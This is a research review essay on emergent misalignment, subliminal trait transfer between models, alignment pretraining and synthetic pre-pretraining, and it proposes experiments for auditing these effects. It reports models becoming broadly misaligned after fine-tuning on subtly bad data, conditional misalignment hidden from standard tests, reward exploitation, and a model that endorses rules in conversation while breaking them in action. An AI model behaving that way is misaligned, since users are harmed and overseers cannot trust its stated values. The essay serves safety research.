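Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on correct code did not cause it, but bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused it more strongly than insecure code did. The difference may be partly because models fine-tuned on code often answer in code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

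It is hard to say how often such models misbehave in general. Most studies use between a handful and about 50 questions, and Domingues and colleagues warn that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off score. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed.

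Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sport. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 83%, although the test included the kind of prompt used in training.

### The same code with a stated purpose

The most informative control is a second dataset in which the user asks for insecure code and gives a reason. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) quotes typical reasons, such as "for my secure coding course", and a note that the flaws are intentional and the purpose legitimate. Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers are identical to those in the original dataset. Yet Betley and colleagues found that training on this version did not make models broadly misaligned.

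Because the code is the same, its syntax and flaws cannot explain the difference. The request changes what the answer implies about its author. A programmer who supplies a flaw when asked is being helpful, but one who slips it into code for an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can associate the second kind of author with other bad behaviour.

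Another possible explanation for the control result is that the model learns to behave differently only when it sees a note about the prompt's purpose, which every educational prompt includes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. These models looked aligned in standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned coding. Good results on standard questions therefore don't rule out misalignment on other prompts.

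One observation counts against this explanation. An AI agent that audited a model trained on the educational version reported that the model also wrote insecure code for ordinary requests, but still behaved safely when a request was clearly harmful. If so, the habit of writing insecure code spread to requests without the note, without the broader misalignment.

Giordani looked for the difference in the gradients, which determine how training on each example changes the weights. Gradients from the same dataset were similar, while those from different datasets were unrelated or opposed. He concludes that the two versions push the model in different and possibly opposing directions. The opposition may be exaggerated, because he centred the gradients before comparing them. For example, if the average gradients were (10, 1) and (10, −1), they would point in almost the same direction. If he subtracted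 their common average, (10, 0), they would become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. The model clearly responds to the user's stated purpose, but the two datasets may still change it in mostly the same way.

### Villains, erosion and distance

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on personas, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate from text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pretraining data, which gave them about 2.1 million directions. They looked for directions that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested the leading candidates by adding them to the activations or subtracting them. The most effective one seems to represent a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

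*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open models. Strengthening just one of them produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text related to these directions repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already learned in pretraining.

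Giordani prefers to describe the effect as erosion, in which fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training and the model returns to its pretrained behaviour. In his examples, the pretrained and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful sentence that the safety-trained model avoided. But erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It had little safety training to lose and was not broadly misaligned at first, but fine-tuning on bad advice affected it about as much as it affected the ordinary version.

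Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer the prompt, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Prompts that told a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. The direction that separates good from bad behaviour also varied between datasets. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

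Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into Python functions, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. So it matters whether the data are code, though not because code is especially dangerous.

The reported drops include one for insecure code rewritten as advice. This is odd because advice is closer to the test questions. A published example may explain it. In that example, the rewritten answer openly mentions the flaw and dismisses it as unimportant, so the assistant is no longer hiding anything. That would fit the idea that the model responds to what an answer implies about its author. The distance and persona explanations may also both be right, if fine-tuning strengthens a bad character mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

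### Traits in lists of numbers

Insecure code at least has something wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data that look entirely innocent, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. They tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
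2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these answers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although it never saw the instruction to love them. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass through lists of numbers in the same way.

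The effect is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal depends on accidental quirks in the weights. Because of these quirks, a fondness for owls slightly shifts which numbers the teacher picks, even though the numbers have no connection to owls. A student can learn the fondness from the numbers if it has the same quirks; otherwise it learns only the number patterns.

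To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine, carried the signal, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, it made the effect 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Noise might also make a model easier to change in general, so this evidence is only suggestive.

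Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" sets how complex it can be. When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, the student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% after training at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different opening instruction from the one in training.

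One group found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got that model to name the target animal almost every time. Both groups used LoRA, so the difference in results probably comes from other training settings.

How the student stores the trait is also unclear. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing a single direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding that direction to an ordinary model produced the effect. The student learned a closely matching direction. Hadley and Gultepe found such a match only when they had created the teacher's preference by adding a direction, not when they had instructed it to have the preference.

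### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized case. If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student towards imitating the teacher, on any input, cannot move it away from what the teacher learned. A model with two weights is enough to see why. Suppose its output is:

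output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input (1, 2) stands for a question about cats, and a higher output means more enthusiasm. Both models start with weights (1, 1), so their output for cats is 3. The teacher then takes a step that adds 0.1 × (1, 2) to its weights, which changes them to (1.1, 1.2) and raises its output for cats to 3.5.

The student never sees the question about cats. It sees an unrelated input, (3, −1), for which the teacher's output is 2.1 and its own is 2. To reduce the gap, it adds 0.1 × (2.1 − 2) × (3, −1), or (0.03, −0.01), to its weights. Its output for cats is now 1.03 + 2 × 0.99 = 3.01, slightly higher than before. The table adds a different input and a student with different starting weights:

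| Student's starting weights | Unrelated input | Teacher's output | Student's output | Student's new weights | Output for cats, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, −1) | 2.1 | 2 | (1.03, 0.99) | 3 → 3.01 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −2) | −1.3 | −1 | (0.97, 1.06) | 3 → 3.09 |
| (2, 0) | (3, −1) | 2.1 | 6 | (0.83, 0.39) | 2 → 1.61 |

With shared starting weights, the change in the output for cats is:

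change = 0.1 × 0.1 × (x · u)²

Here x is the question about cats, u is the unrelated input, and x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ measures their overlap. The overlap is squared because it affects both how much the teacher's new trait changes its output for u and how much the student's correction on u changes its output for x. A square can't be negative, so every unrelated input either strengthens the trait or has no effect.

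In the last row, most of the gap between the student's and teacher's outputs comes from the different starting weights, and correcting it happens to reduce the enthusiasm for cats. This tiny model would still end up with the teacher's weights if it trained on enough different inputs, because no other weights give the same outputs. In a large network, though, many settings of the weights can produce nearly the same lists of numbers, so a student that starts from different weights can match the lists without acquiring the trait.

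Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the argument in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* to networks with many outputs, where gradients take the place of the inputs. They tested it on a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise also recognized digits much better than chance, provided it had started from the same weights as the teacher. The theorem's guarantee holds for a single small step, and over many steps other terms can work against the transfer. The theorem also does not predict how large the transfer will be. In the first row, the student gained only 0.01, compared with the teacher's 0.5.

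### The teacher's role

In the standard experiment, the teacher both writes the data and supplies the trait. Askin and colleagues separated the two. In one method, the student trains on the teacher's answers as usual. In another, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which works on text by any author. The teachers were the misaligned Llama models described above, and the table gives the average share of misaligned answers:

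| Student's training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Teacher's harmless answers to varied requests | 57.6% |
| Teacher's answers to mathematics problems | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own mathematics answers | 28.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities on the dataset's correct answers | 21.8% |

In the last row, the teacher wrote none of the text and the solutions were correct, yet the student became about three times as likely to misbehave. Misalignment spread even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens the student had chosen. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared. Mathematics therefore transmits bad behaviour when a misaligned model with the same origin as the student supplies the targets, but it is not a source of bad behaviour in itself.

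### Pretraining on text about AI

These experiments all change a model after pretraining. Two recent studies show that dispositions can also depend on what a model reads during pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They varied only the text about AI, then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in thousands of two-choice scenarios. In one, it has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant. The researchers had written stories and articles about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second:

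| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

After identical training as assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose the bad option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Each version had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is an easy test for a model trained on thousands of similar stories.

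Adding the text only in the last 1% of training was enough, giving a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, compared with 13.2% for adding it throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a greater advantage for early text. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. In a model with 3 billion parameters, doing this from the start improved choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points, while adding the reflections only in the final stage brought no improvement. But late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers.

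The studies differ in their texts and tests, so they don't show when values are easiest to teach. The early reflections helped with the dilemmas only if the later assistant training used a similar voice. In a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the gain was only about 2 points, so studies of small models may miss effects on dispositions.

Training a model on text about good behaviour doesn't seem to protect it from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this and found no benefit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model fine-tuned on invented documents before it learned to cheat on its training tasks. Such text can change how a model answers questions about its conduct without changing how it later generalizes from bad examples.

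### Why brackets and automata are different

None of these results transfers directly to pre-pretraining. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on what a model has already learned about people. A model trained from random weights on insecure code has no concept of a malicious programmer. It can't distinguish the educational version by its meaning either, because the difference is in English, which it hasn't yet learned. The alignment studies use text that describes how an AI behaves, and strings of brackets contain no such descriptions.

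Subliminal learning seems the closer parallel because it doesn't require readable content, and the number lists in those experiments resemble the lists that models learn to copy or sort in procedural data. But a simple program writes the procedural lists, and it has no traits to pass on. Data from cellular automata and random recurrent networks are a less clear-cut case because neural networks generate them. However, nobody has trained these networks to do anything, and they don't share an architecture or starting weights with the model that learns from their data.

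The parallel would be closer if a trained language model wrote the brackets or automata. Even then, a student with fresh random weights would have little in common with that model. The theorem applies to a teacher one small step from the starting point it shares with the student, not to one that has since trained on billions of tokens. Pre-pretraining also changes all the weights, so the result for full fine-tuning is another reason for doubt.

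The order of training also makes a lasting trait less likely. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, while a model that starts on brackets is then trained on billions of tokens of text. Tice and colleagues found that later training doesn't erase everything, but the influence that lasted in their models came from text about AI.

### Whether early data change how models learn traits

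Early data might still affect a model's dispositions without carrying any trait. They change the weights from which text training starts, and those weights might affect which habits the model picks up from later examples and how far those habits spread. This hypothesis is still open.

Two results make it plausible that early training on symbols could affect how misalignment later spreads. Askin and colleagues found that, in their artificial language, misalignment spread further on tasks the model had learned well. If a first phase on brackets makes a model better at some task, a bad habit learned on that task might also spread further. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly from its activations before the harmful fine-tuning, which accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between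 questions. But they compared questions within a model, not models with different early training, and neither study involved a switch from symbols to text.

Existing methods allow a direct test. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with and without training on brackets, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, about the size Tice and colleagues used. Researchers could give both versions the same assistant training, compare their answers to the alignment questions, then fine-tune both on bad medical advice and measure how far the misalignment spreads. They would need several runs of each version and a control that starts on random tokens.

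A second test could use subliminal learning. Researchers could give the bracket-trained model a preference for one animal, then check whether the baseline acquires that preference when trained on lists of numbers the first model generated. If the preference transfers less well than it does between two baselines trained on the same text in a different order, training on brackets has changed some of the accidental links that subliminal learning seems to depend on.

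## What this means for reviewing data and testing models

In the largest experiments so far, brackets or automata made up about 1% of the training data or less. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models entirely on clean synthetic data, then fine-tune them on a small, curated collection of text, from which the models would learn what words mean. Their reasons are that good text may run out by 2028, that it contains human biases, and that it teaches facts and reasoning together. If this worked, people could review a much larger share of the text a model learns from, but most of its training data would be sequences with no meaning to review.

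### Learning to reason before learning to read

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), from the same MIT group, made the case for this order in an earlier position paper, *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*. They argue that models trained to predict human text learn correlations between words instead of general methods of reasoning, and that later training can't fully correct this.

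In one test, models attempted simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. The models were from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

They also trained programs to play Go on a small board. One learned only from rewards, while another first imitated strong human players and was then penalized for straying from that imitation. The first won 66% of its games against the second, and 92% when the penalty was stricter. They concede that with no penalty and unlimited training, both could end up equally good, so the result may reflect the penalty more than the human games.

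In a third experiment, a small language model had to pick the vector at right angles to a given one. Training by reward alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%. Training on bare answers first and then by reward lowered it from 89% to 80%. Because every version started from a model already trained on text, the result is evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers, not against learning from text.

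Han and colleagues propose training models by reward from the start, on synthetic tasks with a small vocabulary, and keeping facts in an external memory. Lee and colleagues keep next-token prediction and change only the data. Cleaner data won't fix fragile reasoning if prediction itself causes it.

Jiang and colleagues are more cautious and treat procedural data as a warm-up that complements text. They also suggest that because a few lines of code can generate the data, researchers might find a formula for starting weights that has the same effect as training on it. With such a formula, reviewers would have no first-phase data to examine.

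### Self-play without human data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards training without human text. The method starts with two small transformers with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs, and the learner trains on the programs' output.

The programs use the eight commands of one of the obscure languages mentioned above, plus ten shortcuts. For example, the program `+[.++]` outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first plus sign raises a memory cell from 0 to 1, and the brackets repeat their contents until the cell is 0. Inside the brackets, the full stop outputs the cell's value and the two plus signs add 2 to it. The language can express any computation, and every string of commands runs without an error.

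Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The researchers add older programs and altered copies of successful ones.
2. A simulated computer runs the programs, with some random input, to produce sequences of bytes.
3. The learner takes one training step on predicting those sequences.
4. The researchers score each program and adjust the generator to write more programs like the best ones.

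The score can't simply be how hard a sequence is to predict, because random bytes would win. Instead, the researchers use:

reward = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the sequence, θ_now is its current weights, and θ_half is its weights halfway through training so far. P rescales each weight as the optimizer does. Suppose, ignoring P, that two weights have moved by (3, 1) since the halfway point. A program with gradient (−1, 0) gets a reward of 3, because it would push the learner further in a similar direction. One with gradient (1, −3) gets no reward. A sequence that the learner already predicts well has a gradient near zero, so its reward is also near zero. Oddly, because the formula takes an absolute value, a program that would push the learner in exactly the opposite direction gets the same reward. The researchers chose the formula after trying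 several at small scale.

They trained learners with up to about 25 million parameters on up to 34 billion tokens, then tested them on natural data without further training. The loss fell predictably with compute:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the compute, and E is a floor that more compute can't lower. With b at 0.123, ten times the compute removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. The table compares the fitted exponents with published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data:

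| Test data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

These exponents are rough. The same photographs gave 0.066 when the researchers stored the colours in a different order, though they report that the order made no appreciable difference to prediction. A high exponent also doesn't mean good predictions, because the floor is higher for a model that has never seen the data.

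The learners could also infer new tasks from examples in the prompt, and with enough examples they reversed strings and simulated a stack with almost perfect accuracy. The generator produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and other mathematical sequences within 512 rounds, while a search of 164 million random programs found only sequences with constant steps.

Training on random programs in the same language lowered the loss much more slowly, so learning what to generate clearly helped. Self-play did better than data from hand-designed grammars on images, music and speech, but worse on text and code.

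Cowsik and colleagues also used self-play as pre-pretraining. A model with 24 million parameters then needed 320 million tokens of audio to converge instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of photographs instead of 588 million. On all three kinds of data they tried, including text, the gap in loss between models with and without self-play had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These token counts leave out self-play, which can use over 100 times as many tokens as their text dataset contains. The description "zero data" is also slightly overstated, since they used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

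### Whether reasoning separates from knowledge

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by splitting what a model learns into two parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the model's size. D_c is the amount of "contingent" information the model has, such as facts about the world, and D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as copying and recursion. Because the formula adds the terms, learning more of one never makes the other more useful. The experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, since they vary only the universal part. The researchers say that facts must come from contact with the world, and don't propose to replace natural data.

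In an example Han and colleagues discuss, someone's coffee is unbearably hot, and readers expect them to pour it into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one. It is hard to tell whether readers are making an inference about heat or remembering what people usually do.

Research on data filtering gives better evidence that a model can have a general skill without the facts it would apply it to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked this knowledge but answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Non-experts could easily answer the questions with the passage in front of them, though, so the questions tested reading more than reasoning. The models had also learned to read from hundreds of billions of tokens of other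 text, which the synthetic proposal would remove.

Even if the skills are separable, the model has to retain them while it trains on text. The evidence on forgetting is mixed, but the proposal uses a small text collection, which leaves the model less time to overwrite what it learned. Additive gains were also most reliable when text was scarce. A larger obstacle is that more synthetic data doesn't always help, as results with the more complex automata showed, and Lee and colleagues don't yet know how to design automata that could replace text.

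### Values from a small collection of text

Tice and colleagues achieved a large drop in misaligned choices by adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI to ordinary pretraining data. This is the most encouraging evidence that curated text can teach values, but nobody has shown that a small collection would be enough without the ordinary data.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how fragile such values can be. They invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90%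 of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that showed which motive was right, which makes this result less surprising. But it's still a serious problem for the proposal, because developers can't expect every later example to agree with the curated text. It also suggests that the written choices Tice and colleagues tested may not predict what a model does in a task.

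Describing a rule without demonstrating it also had limited effect. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. When the researchers also replaced the documents' demonstrations of these rules with descriptions, the gain shrank.

The last assumption is that less human text means fewer unwanted traits. Tice and colleagues found some support for this: removing most text about AI reduced misaligned choices. But O'Brien and colleagues review two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less able to resist harmful prompts after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge.

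Models can also learn unwanted behaviour without harmful text in their training data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses an artificial world of compounds and health effects to argue that models can generalize unsafe behaviour from safe data. Han and colleagues note that a language model trained by reward can learn to produce gibberish that scores well, so a model could learn to exploit its reward without being trained on text about doing so.

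### Reviewing data that has no content

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first approves any document that contains fewer than two words from a list, which covers about 92% of the pretraining data. A small trained classifier can then check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. Models trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

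Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Filtering worked better in larger models, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than unfiltered ones did.

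Both filters would approve every list of brackets or numbers. This is correct, because the lists contain no dangerous facts, but it doesn't show what skills a model might learn from them. Newer methods have the same limit. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the content of fine-tuning examples to predict which ones will cause misalignment and remove them, but a list of sorted numbers would have no such content to use. On one broad test with GPT-4.1, the method reduced the increase in misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, a difference within the margin of error.

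For simple procedural data, reviewers can check the generator instead of the data. A program that generates brackets is short enough to read in full, and anyone with the program and its random seed can reproduce the data exactly. This allows a much more complete review than is possible for web text.

Self-play is harder to review because the generator is a neural network that changes with the learner. Reviewers could record every program, but there would be far too many to read. Cowsik and colleagues also suggest starting self-play from an already trained model. If the generator came from a text-trained model too, it could have traits to pass on to the learner. Research on subliminal learning shows that models can sometimes pass on traits through numbers that look meaningless.

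A more immediate concern is that general skills learned in a first phase could weaken filters on the text that follows. Models can already use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, and better retrieval might help them do so. A model that learns from less text could also recover missing knowledge with less retraining. If the first phase cut the text a model needs by a third, an attacker could retrain it with 300 million tokens instead of 450 million. That reduction matters because O'Brien and colleagues expect good data, not computing power, to be an attacker's main obstacle. Mistakes in the filter would also matter more, because efficient learners may need only a few missed examples, as Rathi and Radford point out.

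This is only a possibility so far, because no study has measured the savings from training on brackets and automata when a model is retrained after filtering. The existing measurements are on general text, and the savings often shrink against better baselines.

### A test with matched models

One experiment could address behaviour, representations and filtering together. Researchers would train 12 models with 3 billion parameters, three from each of four starting points:

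- random weights, with a carefully tuned scale;
- 500 steps on random tokens;
- 500 steps on crossing brackets;
- 500 steps on automata.

All 12 models would get new embeddings, train on the same 100 billion tokens of text with one harmless subject, such as medicine, filtered out, and then be trained as assistants in the same way. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each of their models. If chip time grows in proportion to parameters and tokens, all 12 of these smaller models together would need about as much as one of theirs.

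The comparison would have three parts:

| What to compare | Test | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The 4,174 scenarios of Tice and colleagues, plus tasks in which the model has to act | Share of misaligned choices and actions |
| Representations | Linear probes for grammar, truthfulness and the filtered subject, trained separately on each model | The best layer, and how many labelled examples the probe needs |
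| Resistance to retraining | Fine-tuning on the filtered subject, and on tasks with 0%, 0.5%, 2% or 10% conflicting examples | Tokens needed to recover the knowledge, and the share of examples that reverses a preference |

The tasks that require action are essential because conversation alone failed to reveal the change in the ship-dispatching model.

The three baseline models would show how much results vary by chance. For example, if misalignment scores typically differ by 3 points between runs, researchers using three runs per group could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. They would need more runs to rule out smaller effects. They should also compare checkpoints with equal loss on text, since a model might behave differently only because it understands the questions better.

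A clear difference in retraining would matter most in practice. If the bracket models recovered medical knowledge from much less text, developers could not assume that a filter tested on ordinary models works as well on pre-pretrained ones. If the models differed only in their probes, auditors would have to retrain their tools but would have no reason to expect worse behaviour.

### Whether this is worth checking now

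There is a good case for not reviewing or testing for these effects. The measured benefits of training on wordless data first are small and often fade, leading models train on far more text than any model in these studies, and there is no direct evidence that such a phase changes behaviour. Other training data is known to have large effects. In the ship-dispatching experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples changed the model's choices by 77 percentage points. Reviewers with limited time should look at fine-tuning data and text about AI first.

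One reason to check anyway is that this phase comes early in training. Minder and colleagues cite studies in which early exposure to data made models more resistant to later fine-tuning, and compare this to critical periods in the development of vision. Those studies don't involve brackets, but they make it risky to assume that a short early phase can't matter. Checking would also matter more if developers moved towards the mostly synthetic training that Lee and colleagues hope for, because results from a phase that makes up 1% of training might no longer apply.

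On balance, the evidence justifies one careful experiment but not new routine safety reviews. In the meantime, developers who use such a phase could publish the generator's code, its random seed and the number of tokens. This would take almost no effort, and outside researchers would need the information to build a matched model later.
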